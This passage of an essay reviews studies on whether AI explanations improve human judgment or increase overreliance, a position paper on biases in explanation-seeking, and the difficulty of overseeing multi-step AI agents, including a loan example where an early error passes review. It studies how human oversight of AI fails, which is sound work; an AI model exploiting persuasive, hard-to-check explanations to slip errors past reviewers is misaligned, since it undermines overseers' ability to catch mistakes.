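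Explanations did not detectably change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often after reading a neutral explanation than after seeing the prediction alone, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style had less effect on reliance, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Keeping the language neutral therefore does not solve the problem, since the neutral explanation was the one that clearly increased reliance.

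SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes two experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues which suggest that explanations can also inform. In the first, people solved visual puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes. When the AI was wrong, those who read a written explanation recovered from its error 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences in recovery between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

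In the second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who read its written explanations were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answers. They were the only group to do better than the AI, and they recovered from its errors most often.

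A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage in front of her. If the AI claims that an argument confuses cause and correlation, she can reread the argument to see whether it does. Checking a verbal account of a visual pattern means translating the words back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. This fits a theory Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023, that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. But the two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation, so ease of checking may not be the only reason for the contrast.

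The theory also fits the innovation experiment. An evaluator can look up a fact in a proposal, but to test the claim that an idea lacks originality she has to redo the whole assessment, which is harder than accepting a well-written explanation.

Explanations may even replace checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted about as many recommendations as before, so the shift in attention did no measurable harm there. Similarly, a loan officer who reads why the system marked an applicant as high risk but doesn't open the applicant's file sees only the system's account of the case.

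### Too much explanation and too little

Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that users misjudge what an explanation is worth. They expect this to lead people to look for too many explanations in some situations and too few in others.

In their account, people seek too many explanations mainly because of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. In their example, someone keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will help prevent it, even though the outcome depends on things that nobody in the room can change. Each answer makes the user feel more capable, so they ask again, but the decision doesn't improve.

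They trace insufficient seeking to five other biases:

- automation bias, or relying too much on a machine and discounting evidence against it
- unrealistic optimism, which makes risks seem not worth reading about
- impact bias, or overestimating how bad one will feel and for how long
- the illusion of knowledge, or believing that one already understands the system
- confirmation bias, or preferring information that supports what one already thinks

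The drop-out experiment supports some of this position paper's claims. People who skim an explanation because the AI has confirmed their view may well think they have nothing to learn, as the illusion of knowledge implies. The results fit automation bias less well, because participants rejected the AI's correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them. They lost at least as many right answers by distrusting the AI as by trusting it.

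Confirmation bias fits the results worst. Beretta and Rinzivillo suggest that a user whose intuition matches the AI's recommendation may "engage deeply" with the reasons for it. But participants in the drop-out experiment spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that disagreed. They may still have been biased in how they weighed the advice, since they kept their own answer in most disagreements.

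Neither experiment tests the claim about excessive seeking, because participants could not ask for more than they were shown. The researchers also did not measure fear or optimism. The argument is hard to refute as it stands, because one can attribute frequent requests for explanations to the illusion of control and infrequent requests to automation bias. To test it, researchers would have to ask people how useful, unpleasant and informative they expect an explanation to be, then compare these estimates with what happens when they read it.

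The innovation experiment points to a failure other than asking for too many reasons or too few. The reasons were on the screen, and evaluators who saw them rejected more often, following the AI. Beretta and Rinzivillo acknowledge that fluent explanations can increase reliance on an AI, but as a remedy they propose designing explanations that people will want to read. If the reasons are persuasive and hard to check, getting more people to read them could make oversight worse.

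### When an AI acts in many steps

Beretta and Rinzivillo think these problems are most serious for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little supervision. Besides understanding a single result, a person overseeing an agent has to foresee where a step will lead and decide whether to intervene.

An agent that explains everything may be no easier to supervise. In their example, an agent drafting a document or planning a project gives its approach, its assumptions and the alternatives it considered at every step, and the user spends so much time reading that she can't finish the task. If the agent takes 40 steps and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, she will read for over 13 minutes, mostly about steps that went as expected. People in the drop-out experiment hurried past advice of that kind.

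It is also difficult to decide when to give an explanation. Before the agent acts, an explanation can help the user plan but may overload her. While the agent is acting, an explanation gives her a chance to intervene but interrupts whatever else she is doing. Afterwards she can read it without interruption, but any harm has already been done. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly divide the oversight of agents into steering them, monitoring them in real time and auditing their work afterwards. They argue that agents require more than a human who approves what they do.

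Suppose a bank's AI agent collects an applicant's documents, works out her income, compares it with her debts and drafts a refusal. When working out her income, it misses her earnings from a part-time job. The reason given in the draft is that her income is too low for the loan, which follows correctly from the wrong figure. The loan officer, who expected a refusal, finds the reason sensible and signs. An explanation of the last step could not have helped him catch the mistake, which was in an earlier step that looked routine.

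A shorter explanation might help if it appeared beside the evidence. The agent could list the income it had found next to the payslips and bank statements it had used, so the officer could compare them in a few seconds. Checking would then take less effort than redoing the work, which is when Vasconcelos expects people to engage. However, participants in both experiments judged one recommendation at a time, so researchers still don't know whether people keep making such comparisons when an agent asks for the fortieth approval of the day.
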